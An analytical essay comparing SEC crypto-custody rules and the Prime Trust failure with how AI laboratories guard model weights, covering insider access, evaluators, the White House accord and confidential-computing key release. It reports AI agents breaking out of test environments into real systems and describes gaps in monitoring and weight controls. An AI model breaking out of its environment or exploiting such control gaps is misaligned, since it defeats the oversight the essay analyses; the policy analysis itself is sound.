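In 2023 the SEC proposed widening the custody rule for advisers. Gensler (2023), in *Statement on Proposed Rules Regarding Investment Adviser Custody*, argued that Congress had given the SEC new powers after Madoff's fraud, and that it should use them to make sure advisers do not "inappropriately use, lose, or abuse" investors' assets.

Under the proposal, a custodian would have "possession or control" of an asset if it had to participate in any change in the asset's beneficial ownership, its participation carried out the transaction, and the change could not happen until the custodian was involved.

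Suppose the teacher's adviser creates a key for $20,000 of her tokens, gives it to her bank and keeps a copy. The bank does not have control, because the adviser can still sell the tokens without telling it. If the bank creates the key on its own equipment and never shows it to him, he has to ask the bank to make any transfer. The SEC suggested that a custodian could meet the test by generating and keeping the keys so that the adviser could not change ownership without the custodian's involvement.

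This makes the problem more manageable, because the bank can concentrate on never giving the adviser a chance to copy the key. But under a literal reading of the test, the bank would also fail if its own clerk had a photograph of the key, and it might never know. Davis Wright Tremaine (2023) noted the SEC had conceded that "proving exclusive control of a crypto asset may be more challenging" than for traditional assets. The law firm thought it unclear whether anyone could hold crypto in compliance with the proposal.

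The test would suit a weights custodian in one respect, because it describes an organization that must take part before anyone can act. But a bank can create the teacher's key itself, while a laboratory creates its own weights and may have copied them many times before a custodian is involved.

Two SEC commissioners criticised the proposal's treatment of crypto. One of them, Mark Uyeda (2023), called it a "no-win" scenario. An adviser could keep crypto at a bank, but banking regulators were warning banks against concentrating on crypto business. The SEC also questioned whether state trust companies, which hold assets for other people under a state charter and usually do not lend or take deposits, offered enough protection. According to Akin's *SEC Allows State-Chartered Trust Companies to Serve as Crypto Custodians*, the SEC asked whether it should accept only banks and savings associations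 under federal supervision.

Hester Peirce (2023) objected that the SEC was using a proposal to announce what the existing rule already meant, which put advisers at risk before any vote on a final rule. She also doubted that more custodians would appear. A 2022 SEC staff bulletin, SAB 121, made firms that held crypto for customers record the obligation as a liability on their balance sheets, which deterred banks from offering custody.

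In its *IAA Letter to SEC on Safeguarding Advisory Client Assets Proposal*, the Investment Adviser Association objected that the proposed rule would count the authority to trade as custody and require advisers to obtain written promises from custodians. It saw the second requirement as making advisers police other regulated firms. Five crypto investment firms asked the SEC to allow self-custody in at least some circumstances. According to Blockworks' *Bain Capital Crypto Among 5 Firms Bashing SEC’s Proposed Custody Rule*, they argued that supporting a new coin takes "a large upfront investment of operational resources" and that a custodian decides for business reasons whether to make it. An adviser whose client owned an unpopular coin might therefore have no lawful place to keep it.

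The last point is the strongest, because a rule that requires an outside custodian works only if some custodian will take the asset, and nobody can make a bank support a new blockchain. The SEC withdrew the proposal and 13 others in June 2025.

### Prime Trust and the wallets it could not open

Prime Trust, a Nevada trust company that held cash and cryptocurrency for other businesses' customers, failed while the SEC was considering the comments on its 2023 proposal. According to Nevada's financial regulator, a customer asked for a large withdrawal in December 2021, and Prime Trust discovered that it had lost access to the keys for some of its older wallets. A custodian can lose access to assets in this way without any theft.

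The coins had not moved and were visible to anyone on the blockchain, so an accountant who compared the balances there with Prime Trust's records could have found that they matched. To discover that the company had lost access to the wallets, she would have had to ask it to sign a test message or move a small amount from each one.

Prime Trust bought more cryptocurrency to meet the withdrawals, and the regulator alleged that it paid with customers' money from pooled accounts. In June 2023 the regulator ordered the company to stop business and asked a court to appoint a receiver. According to the regulator, Prime Trust owed customers about $85.7 million in cash but had $2.9 million, and owed them about $69.5 million in cryptocurrency but had $68.6 million. The shortage had largely shifted from cryptocurrency to cash, as one would expect if the company had used customers' cash to replace the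 missing cryptocurrency. Prime Trust filed for bankruptcy that August.

Prime Trust's independence from the firms that used it did not help, because independence protects clients from their adviser but does not make the custodian competent. The pooled accounts made things worse by letting the company cover its mistake with other people's money. A weights custodian could fail in the same way. If a laboratory had only encrypted copies of a model and the custodian lost the key, the model would be gone. A sensible laboratory would insist on backup keys, each of which would also need guarding.

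### Trust companies and brokers in 2025

In January 2025 the SEC withdrew an accounting bulletin that had deterred banks from holding customers' crypto. Advisers who needed somewhere to put clients' crypto were still unsure which state trust companies met the law's definition of a bank. On 30 September the SEC's staff wrote that, if certain conditions were met, they would not recommend enforcement action against an adviser or fund that treated a state trust company as a bank for holding crypto and the cash needed to trade it.

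Under the letter, an adviser must have a reasonable basis for believing that the state's banking regulator has authorised the company to hold crypto, both before hiring it and every year afterwards (Dechert, 2025). Davis Polk's *Investment Management Funds Regulatory Update* (2025) adds that the company must have written policies for safeguarding the assets. It must also have independent audit reports, keep clients' holdings separate and lend them out only with consent. The adviser must tell clients about the risks and reasonably conclude that the arrangement is in their best interest.

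BCLP's *SEC Opens the Vault* quotes Commissioner Peirce, who welcomed the letter as an end to a "guessing game" for advisers. Commissioner Caroline Crenshaw criticised the letter, partly because the staff had loosened an important protection without asking for public comment.

Prime Trust is a reasonable test of the conditions. Nevada had licensed it, so requiring state authorisation would not have kept customers away. An annual report on its controls might have revealed the inaccessible wallets, but only if the accountant had made the company show that it could still use each key.

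In December 2025 the SEC's staff also said that a broker could treat itself as possessing a blockchain security if it had access to the security and could transfer it, protected the keys through reasonable written controls, and knew of no serious weakness in the blockchain. The broker no longer had to show, as it did in 2019, that nobody else could have a copy of the key, so a clerk who had photographed it might go unnoticed. Prime Trust would have failed this test because it could not transfer the coins in its locked wallets.

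### When an adviser may hold the keys

On 1 October 2026 the SEC proposed to let advisers hold some crypto keys themselves. Dechert's *Proposed Custody Rules For Investment Advisers And Registered Funds* (2026) describes this self-custody exception as intentionally limited to the period before a custodian becomes available. The proposal would also turn the staff's position on state trust companies into a rule, and would renumber the advisers' custody rule as Rule 223-1, under the section of the Advisers Act that Congress added after Madoff's fraud.

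Suppose a company issues shares as tokens on a new blockchain, and the teacher's adviser wants to buy $20,000 of them for her. He asks several custodians, but none supports the blockchain yet. Before he takes the keys, he must record in writing that he has a reasonable basis for believing that no qualified custodian will hold the token. He may not cite a custodian's high fees as the reason. He must check again at least every quarter, and if a trust company starts accepting the token in the eighth month, he must move her tokens there as soon as reasonably practicable.

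In the meantime he must document that his firm has the expertise to protect this token. According to A&O Shearman's *SEC Proposes Crypto Asset Custody Framework For Investment Advisers And Regulated Funds* (2026), only people he designates and the firm supervises may have access to the keys. At least two of them, one from management, must authorise each transfer. The teacher's tokens must be at an address that holds no other client's tokens.

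Legal 500's *SEC Proposes to Modernize Custody Rules, Including as to Crypto Assets* (2026) explains that the firm must generate and store the keys securely and make sure departing employees do not keep any. It can license another company's wallet software if that company cannot see the keys or move the tokens alone. The firm must also assess its cybersecurity risks and review its safeguards at least once a year. If it receives tokens it did not ask for, it does not break the rule immediately, but it must comply or find a custodian as soon as it reasonably can.

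The firm must obtain an internal control report within six months and then every year. A SOC 1 Type 2 report would meet this requirement, but a Type 1 report would not, because it covers only the design of the controls on a given date.

The teacher would receive a quarterly statement listing the address of her tokens, the blockchain, the amount and every transaction. It must include a notice urging her to compare it with the blockchain. She and the adviser must also agree in writing to treat the tokens as "financial assets" and him as a "securities intermediary", the legal position of a broker that holds shares for its customers. The agreement is meant to keep her tokens from his creditors if he fails. This matters because neither federal deposit insurance nor SIPC would cover her losses. The relevant commercial law varies by state, so her protection would depend partly on which state's law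 the agreement specified.

A fund's board would also have to review the adviser's finding every quarter and decide each year whether the asset would receive reasonable care. The board would name the people allowed to use the keys, and one of the two who authorise a transfer would have to be an officer of the fund. These conditions would replace Rule 17f-2 for crypto held by a fund's adviser, although the joint authorisation comes from the 1941 vault rules.

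### Two people who answer to the same owner

The joint authorisation has the same weakness as the two-person rule at the vault, because the second person's job can depend on the first. It is weaker still for an ordinary client, because the adviser chooses both people with no board involved.

Unlike Madoff's clients, who could not look up his holdings at DTC, the teacher can look up an address on a public blockchain. But the adviser supplies the address, and he could give her a stranger's or give two clients the same one. In either case the balance would look right. She would have better evidence if he had to sign a message with the key to that address to show that he controlled it, and better still if the accountant checked that no other client's statement listed the same address.

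The accountant therefore matters a great deal, and the proposal would relax the rule about who can do the work. The SEC wants to drop the 2009 condition that the accountant be registered with and inspected by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, but it would still require the accountant to be independent. Proskauer's *SEC Proposes Custody Rule Modernizations For Investment Advisers And Investment Companies* (2026) reports the SEC's reasoning that the board's inspections focus on audits of public companies and do not cover work done only for the custody rule. Advisers could choose from more accountants, and audits might cost less.

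The SEC has a point, because a good inspection of an accounting firm's work for a listed company reveals little about how the firm checks a small adviser's keys. But the condition also kept out firms that nobody reviewed, as was the case with Friehling's. The change would come just as some advisers gained permission to hold clients' assets themselves, leaving the accountant no outside custodian to ask. Accountants who test crypto controls also need technical skills that neither version of the rule guarantees.

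### The shared key

The proposal's definition of self-custody creates another difficulty. An adviser would have self-custody if he possessed "any portion" of the key materials, meaning all or part of the private keys needed to move the asset. Authority to obtain the keys would still count as custody, but not as self-custody. The SEC reasons that losing even one share of a key could permanently lock a client out of her assets, and that anyone holding a share has some opportunity to misuse it.

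Many owners of crypto use wallets that need several keys, a simple kind of threshold approval. Suppose the teacher, her daughter and the adviser each have one of three keys, and any two can move the tokens. The adviser cannot take the tokens alone, and if one key is lost the other two still work. Under the proposal he would have self-custody, because he has one key. The SEC also believes that an adviser relying on the exception must have exclusive possession of the key materials. Dechert therefore warns that arrangements in which clients or their agents share the keys would no longer be available, and suggests that firms comment on this.

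If Dechert is right, the proposal would let an adviser who now needs the client's consent act with only a colleague's. Exclusive possession makes sense when the holder is a bank with no say over investments, since every additional keyholder is a possible thief, but much less sense when the holder is the adviser, from whom a custody rule is supposed to protect the client. Anyone writing a rule for model weights would face the same choice, because the laboratory would both use the weights and want to hold all the keys to them.

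### Atkins's case and Peirce's reservation

Paul Atkins, who became the SEC's chairman in 2025, said in the SEC's announcement (2026) that crypto had grown from a "niche curiosity" since 2008 while the rules had not kept pace. Crypto Valley Journal's *SEC proposes crypto custody rules for investment advisers* (2026) reports that he also said custody services for a new crypto asset can arrive many months after its launch. During those months, an adviser who follows the present rule has to keep clients out of the asset.

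Many clients would be safer if they had to wait for a qualified custodian, since a new token that no bank will hold is risky to own. But advisers don't always wait, as Galois's use of FTX showed. An adviser who holds the keys under inspection is probably safer than an unregulated exchange, provided that he uses the exception only where no qualified custodian exists. The adviser decides whether one exists, and no regulator or custodian has to agree beforehand.

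Peirce supports clearer rules but would have preferred the proposal to use "shelf-custody" for an adviser who holds a client's keys, because to her true self-custody means that investors hold their own. The Block's *SEC proposes framework allowing investment advisers, funds to self-custody crypto* (2026) quotes her view that regulators should "zealously protect investors' right to self-custody" and should not force investors to use anyone else. If the teacher holds her own key, no adviser can steal the tokens without first getting the key from her, but she bears the risk of losing it.

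The exception may also matter less for bitcoin than some early reports suggested. For clients other than regulated funds, the custody rule covers only "funds" and "securities", and A&O Shearman notes that the SEC regards bitcoin, ether and solana as generally neither. An adviser holding the teacher's bitcoin would usually fall outside these conditions, and so would not need a surprise examination or a control report under this rule. The rule for regulated funds does cover bitcoin, but several custodians already accept it, so a fund's adviser would rarely be able to find that none was available. The strictest conditions would thus apply to new tokens in small amounts.

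Industry lawyers had been asking for something like the exception. In December 2025, *Custody Rule Modernization* (Brennan and Stolkin, 2025) proposed safeguards for advisers who hold crypto without a qualified custodian. Sarah Brennan is general counsel of the investment firm Delphi Ventures and Jay Stolkin is a lawyer at Multicoin Capital, and both firms stood to benefit.

### The state of the proposal

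The draft had entered White House review on 25 August 2026, according to The Defiant's *SEC Crypto Custody Rewrite Enters White House Review* (2026). In September the Clarity Act, a bill to regulate crypto markets, failed in the Senate on a 49–50 vote to end debate, which needed 60 votes to pass. Atkins said the SEC would act within its existing powers.

The proposal appeared in the Federal Register on 6 October. It runs to 760 pages and contains more than 300 questions, including whether tokens on private blockchains need different safeguards. Dechert expects the conditions for self-custody to bring significant costs and thinks the SEC's treatment of discretionary trading could widen the rule considerably. The SEC set 7 December 2026 as the deadline for comments.

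Gesmer Updegrove's *The SEC Wants To Make Crypto Custody Easier* (2026) stressed in November that the SEC had not adopted the proposal and that firms could not yet rely on it to change their custody arrangements. The 2025 letter still covers state trust companies. The present rule gives advisers no approved way to hold the keys to a client's blockchain securities. Funds have been able to keep their own securities since 1940, but few boards have wanted the responsibility.

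## Who holds frontier weights and who can grant access, 2023 to 2026

A fund that keeps its own securities must send two people to the vault and accept unannounced counts. AI laboratories also keep their own model weights, their most valuable asset, but no comparable rule appears to govern who may access them. The developers of the leading closed models, including OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, do not publish the weights. Each laboratory largely decides how many copies exist, where they are and who may use them.

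### Where the copies are

A laboratory needs its weights in several places at once. It trains the model on a cluster of thousands of processors, which saves copies of the unfinished model, known as checkpoints, at intervals. Researchers test these checkpoints or train them further. The finished model then runs on many more machines to serve customers.

Google, Meta and xAI run their own large data centres. Anthropic relies heavily on Amazon's and Google's machines, and OpenAI on those of Microsoft, Oracle and others. In these arrangements the laboratory controls the accounts and software, while another company controls the building and hardware. That company might be able to read the weights from a machine's memory, unless the processors keep data encrypted there, a technique called confidential computing.

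Cloud companies also sell access to the models directly, as Amazon does through its Bedrock service. *Data protection*, part of the documentation for Amazon's cloud division, AWS, says that after a laboratory delivers a model, Amazon copies the laboratory's software into an account that the Bedrock team owns and operates. Each laboratory has one such account in each region. The laboratory's staff cannot enter these accounts, so they cannot see Bedrock's logs or what customers type.

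AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* mentions closed models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. It describes a "zero operator access" approach to customers' data, with exceptions for detecting abuse. For example, Amazon keeps all traffic to Claude Fable 5 for up to 30 days for automated checks. These promises concern what customers send and receive, so they don't establish which Amazon employees could reach the weights.

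Microsoft says in its documentation that it hosts OpenAI's models in its Azure environment, separately from the services OpenAI runs, and that OpenAI cannot see Azure customers' prompts. Google offers Claude as a managed service on its cloud. Google both develops Gemini and hosts it, much like an investment adviser who owns the brokerage that holds its clients' assets.

Amazon's copy is most like the teacher's account at the bank, because Anthropic cannot access it. But the bank holds the teacher's only $400,000, whereas Anthropic keeps the original of everything it sends to Amazon. An Anthropic executive who wants to run Claude without its filters therefore does not need Bedrock. Anthropic also chooses which models to deliver, so it can withhold its newest one.

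The cloud companies also have financial ties to the laboratories. Amazon and Google have invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, and Microsoft held about 27 per cent of OpenAI after a restructuring in October 2025. If Microsoft's shares carried proportional voting rights, that stake was large enough for Microsoft to count as a related person under the SEC's custody rule.

Microsoft also has its own rights to OpenAI's models. In November 2023, when OpenAI's board briefly dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, Microsoft's Satya Nadella said in an interview that his company had the rights and the capability to carry on if OpenAI disappeared. In 2025, the two companies announced that Microsoft's rights to the models would last until 2032. Microsoft therefore does more than store a copy for OpenAI, but nothing in the arrangement requires it to refuse requests from OpenAI's own executives.

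### Two approvals and a limit on outgoing data

In May 2025 Anthropic activated AI Safety Level 3, a set of protections for models that might help someone make biological or chemical weapons. Its security measures were meant to stop non-state attackers from stealing the weights. Anthropic said they included "two-party authorization", controls on the software on employees' computers, a formal process for changing systems, and limits on the rate of outgoing data.

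The last measure is to limit outgoing traffic, which slows theft because model weights are large files. Copying out a terabyte of weights would take about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second but more than nine days at 10 megabits per second, so someone would have time to notice the slower theft. Anthropic said its systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth suggests a theft. It expected the limits to become low enough that even an attacker deep inside its systems would find it very difficult to steal weights undetected.

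Laboratories must still send weights to the cloud providers that serve their models, so someone has to be able to approve a large transfer. An executive with that authority, or with authority over the person who has it, can move the model through the approved route. The limit on transfer speed also does not stop the executive from running the model where it is.

Anthropic tightened its security again in 2026. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) reports that the company had reduced the number of people and programs with standing (always-on) access to systems that contain model weights or customer data. Anthropic had also set its clusters to block all outbound traffic by default and moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

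According to the same post, Anthropic often gives outside cybersecurity testers models without the usual filters, because the filters would hide what the models can do. In July it disclosed that Claude models running without these filters had broken into real computer systems from a testing environment that should have been sealed but had an internet connection. Anthropic paused the outside tests, then asked every organisation doing them to commit to practices including sealed environments, checks before each test and real-time monitoring.

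These are sensible conditions for an access grant, but Anthropic wrote them, decides who must follow them and can waive them. It is also building controls to prevent employees from "accidentally" running AI agents with weaker protections, but these controls would not necessarily stop a senior person who did it deliberately.

### RAND's five security levels

In May 2024 the research institute RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo and colleagues, which is now commonly used to judge how well model weights are protected. It identified 38 ways to attack a laboratory's weights and proposed five levels of protection, each defined by the kind of attacker it should probably stop.

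| Security level | Attacker the laboratory could probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals making a moderate effort or attacking many targets at once |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | The ordinary operations of leading state hacking agencies |
| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable of those agencies |

Laboratories' stated security goals can be roughly compared with RAND's levels. Anthropic's 2025 protections, aimed at attackers other than states, come close to the third level for outsiders. Google DeepMind's safety framework of February 2025 used RAND's scale directly, recommending roughly the second level for models that could give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, and higher levels for models that could greatly speed up AI research. Both companies set these targets for themselves, and the targets don't show what security they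 have achieved.

The forum post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* points out that the company's policy promised less protection against "insiders" without fully defining them. The post argues that most readers would take the word to mean people who work at Anthropic. Amazon and Google employees who can reach the machines would then be outsiders, and Anthropic would have to be able to stop them. If they count as insiders, the policy promises less protection against a cloud company's own executives than many readers would assume. The dispute is about a copy of the weights that Anthropic shares with a company it does not run.

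A high score would not settle whether executives could obtain the weights either. RAND counts insiders as a threat from the third level up, but staff may not see a chief executive's order as a threat, so a laboratory that could keep out a foreign intelligence service could still give its chief executive the weights on request.

### What binds the chief executive

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends the safeguards a powerful model needs. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, issued in April 2025, the company's leadership, including the chief executive, can approve or reject these recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

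The law has begun to address insiders. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer or modification by internal as well as external parties. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* in response to this act and the European Union's AI Act. But the California law lets each developer decide who is authorised, so a transfer by a chief executive with the power to approve it may never count as unauthorised.

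That leaves the board, which can dismiss him. OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, he was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats. The dispute was not about access to weights, but it showed that a board's formal power may have little effect when staff and investors want to keep the executive.

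After the 2025 restructuring, the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI kept control of its safety decisions, under commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that had campaigned against the restructuring, argued that early signs suggested the nonprofit was not exercising the oversight it should. Even if the coalition is wrong, the nonprofit can only act on decisions brought to its attention, and these might not include a quiet change to the list of people who can access the weights.

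### Employees who changed a live chatbot

The best-known cases of insiders altering an AI system without permission come from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In February 2025, users of its chatbot, Grok, noticed an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The company removed the instruction, and Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee had added it without asking anyone.

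Three months later, Grok began answering unrelated questions on X with claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, bypassing its review process. The company promised to publish the instructions, add checks to stop employees changing them without review, and have a team monitor the chatbot's answers around the clock.

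In both cases the insider changed the system prompt, the text that the software places before every conversation, and left the weights alone. Users noticed because Grok's answers changed, and restoring the old prompt brought back the old behaviour. If an insider instead retrained the weights to favour himself on rare occasions, users would have much less to notice.

In February 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted them on an internet forum. In January 2024 an employee of an early customer of the French lab Mistral leaked a version of one of Mistral's models. Both companies knew about the leaks but could not get the copies back.

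xAI's new checks would make a repeat by a junior employee harder, but they would not bind Musk.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to letting outside evaluators work inside it, and Altman pledged to do the same. Anthropic began with METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors.

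According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can publicly dispute these redactions without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, which reviews biological risks, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs approval to publish.

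In an earlier project, METR spent about 11 weeks studying how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which bears directly on Forethought's fear that one laboratory might pull away from its rivals. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. An Anthropic co-founder said that this work was separate from the new commitment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning behind them.

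OpenAI had already let in three outside researchers once, after its AI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they spent six days on site. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced longer visits by four organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes many of the terms.

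| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Misbehaviour by models in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results | One training run at first, a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI picks the staff Apollo may speak to and can withhold some information |
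| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise of access to checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside the company for four months, with the right to explain publicly what limited its work. But thezvi argues that this falls well short of the employee-level access Altman pledged, and notes that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed made similar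 complaints.

The rules on interviews are the most restrictive. If an engineer tells Apollo that an executive ordered him to copy an unreleased model, Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The teacher's accountant would have a much harder job if she needed the adviser to confirm what the teacher had told her before she could report it.

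METR's position at Anthropic is stronger, and an executive there might hesitate to make an improper access grant if he thought METR could learn of it and publish it. But evaluators at both companies observe and report, and their published terms give them no power to refuse or delay a grant. Each company also chose its own evaluators.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Trump called the approach "self-policing", according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* by the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026).

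Each company agreed to four layers of control. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the first is a set of internal controls that monitor models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and ensure that the models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team checks that these controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses them. An independent board committee receives all the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

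The outside auditor resembles the accountant who reports on a custodian's internal controls, except that the SEC tells that accountant what to cover. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord appoints no common auditor and sets no single testing method. The accord's controls are mainly meant to catch models that misbehave, so an auditor could finish the work without asking who had copied the weights. A company could add that question, but the accord does not require it to.

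The board committee has more potential, because directors can discipline a chief executive, but how much it could do varies by company. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes, so the directors on the committee would depend on him for their seats. The accord states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but until that happens, a company that ignored the accord would face little more than embarrassment.

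### The government's refusal in June 2026

However, an outside body has already refused access to a leading model. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 12 June that the Trump administration was blocking foreign governments, companies and individuals from using Anthropic's most advanced models. Anthropic responded by cutting off all its customers' access to them. Unlike an evaluator, the government did not need Anthropic's consent to restrict access.

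Anthropic called the action a misunderstanding and said it was working to restore access. It warned that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

The June order restricted customers but did not move the weights, and Anthropic's own staff could still run them. A statute of the kind Anthropic described could have the same gap, because an executive could use a model privately without deploying it.

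## Holding the decryption key: technical means of outside control, 2024 to 2026

The June 2026 order could not stop an executive from running a model in private. To prevent that, an outsider would have to hold something the model cannot run without.

### Why a copy in a vault controls nothing

Suppose a law required a laboratory to deposit its newest model with a bank, much as funds once deposited share certificates. The model has one trillion parameters, or weights. Developers often store each weight in two bytes and may compress it to one to make the model cheaper to run, so the file is two terabytes or one. A link that carries 100 gigabits (12.5 gigabytes) a second would copy the larger file in 160 seconds and the smaller in 80.

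However well the bank guarded its copy, the copy would not constrain the chief executive, because he would still have the original. The copy would help if a fire destroyed the laboratory's machines, and an inspector could compare it with the model in use to find out whether anyone had altered the weights. But the bank could not refuse an access grant, so it would fail the SEC's 2023 participation test, under which a custodian controls an asset only if nobody can transfer it without the custodian's involvement.

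The bank would do better to hold a decryption key. Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the key can read it, and a typical key is 32 bytes long, whatever the size of the file. The laboratory could leave encrypted copies in every data centre it rents, and whoever held the key would decide whether any of them could be used.

Outside control through the decryption key fails if the laboratory kept a readable copy of the weights from before it handed over the key. To prevent that, the training cluster would have to encrypt every checkpoint from the start, with a key that the staff never saw.

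The weights must also be readable while the model runs, and anyone who administers an ordinary computer can copy what is in its memory. A custodian that released the key to such a machine, even briefly, could permanently lose control of the model. Holding the key therefore protects the weights only if the machine that receives it can prevent its own operator from copying them.

### How a machine qualifies for the key

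Confidential computing is meant to keep data unreadable while a program is using it. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains that the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip uses them to sign reports, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. When a protected program starts, the chip creates a new key and uses it to encrypt everything the program keeps in memory. It destroys the key when the program stops. An engineer who inspects the memory while the program is running finds only scrambled data.

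The chip also calculates a fingerprint of the software it has loaded. Changing a single line of the software changes the fingerprint. A remote computer can check a signed report of these fingerprints, called an attestation, before sending anything secret.

NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* sets out how a company can use this to run its model on somebody else's computers:

1. The developer builds and signs an image, which is the complete package of software that will run the model. It encrypts the weights and writes the key-release policy. It then puts the policy and the key in its own key-management service.
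2. The company that runs the data centre sets up the hardware and starts the image on it. At this point it has only scrambled weights.
3. A verifier, which is a separate program, sends the machine a random number that it will use only once.
4. The machine's processors return signed evidence about the hardware and software. The evidence includes the random number, so nobody can pass off an old reply as a new one.
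5. The verifier compares the evidence with the policy and with a list of approved fingerprints. It rejects a machine with unexpected software or with a security feature switched off.
6. A program called the key broker checks who is asking and what the verifier found. It then sends the key through an encrypted channel into the machine's protected memory.
7. The software unlocks the weights inside that memory and begins to accept requests.

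NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* adds that the system must withhold the key whenever something does not match. It must also log each check and each release, without recording the key, the weights or anything users type.

If an engineer at the data centre adds a line of code that saves the unlocked weights to a disk, the code's fingerprint changes and the broker refuses to release the key. To add the line after the machine has the key, he would have to get into a running program, which the developer should have built without any means of logging in. Trask and colleagues give remote login as an example of a feature that would ruin the protection, because an administrator could use it to change the code after the chip had signed its report.

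A matching fingerprint shows that the software is the approved version, but someone still has to read the code to know whether it is safe. The same paper recommends software that anyone can rebuild from its source code with an identical fingerprint, so that an outside inspector could confirm that the code he read is the code that runs. The lowest layers are secret, so he would have to trust the chip's manufacturer for those. Researchers have shown that attackers with physical access can sometimes defeat these chips, and the inspector could not tell from a valid signature whether a thief had already extracted the signing key.

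The protection resembles what a bank provides for an adviser's clients. A data-centre company that wanted to read the weights would probably need the chip manufacturer's help, just as a dishonest adviser usually needs help from inside the bank. Trask and colleagues estimate that the protection reduces computing speed by less than 5 per cent.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes the Weight Custody Manifest, a free standard that the confidential-computing company OPAQUE released in September 2026. It is for developers whose customers insist on running a model on their own computers or in a data centre inside their own country. A contract can forbid these customers to copy the weights, but the developer has no technical means of enforcing the ban after delivery.

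Under the standard, the developer signs a set of conditions and delivers encrypted weights. When the customer starts the model, a key broker checks the machine much as in NVIDIA's scheme. The processors' signed reply also includes a temporary key specific to that start, and the broker encrypts the model's key so that only that running program can decrypt it. A thief who intercepted the encrypted key could not use it on another machine. The developer can withdraw access if the conditions change.

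The standard is still a preview for software developers. OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100, a graphics processor (GPU) widely used for AI, and on AMD and Intel servers at Microsoft and Google. Two separate builds of its software tools produced identical output across 5,948 files.

The public demonstration runs the broker and the model's software as one ordinary program on one computer, with made-up evidence and a placeholder key. The accompanying suite of 91 checks also uses made-up certificates and skips the cryptographic check of the GPU. Passing all 91 shows that the logic works as written, but a developer who wanted to rely on real hardware would need a separate test on the machine it planned to use.

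Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, summed up the purpose as "WCM protects the model from the customer". The developer keeps control of a model it has delivered, which in the SEC's terms is closer to self-custody than to independent custody.

### The developer writes the conditions

The same is true of the other products. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes three parties who cannot trust each other. The model's owner fears that a data centre's administrators will steal the model, the data centre's operator fears malicious software from tenants, and the people who supply data distrust the other two. The paper treats the model's owner as a single party, so an executive who orders his staff to misuse the model is acting as the owner, and the system is not designed to treat his order as a threat.

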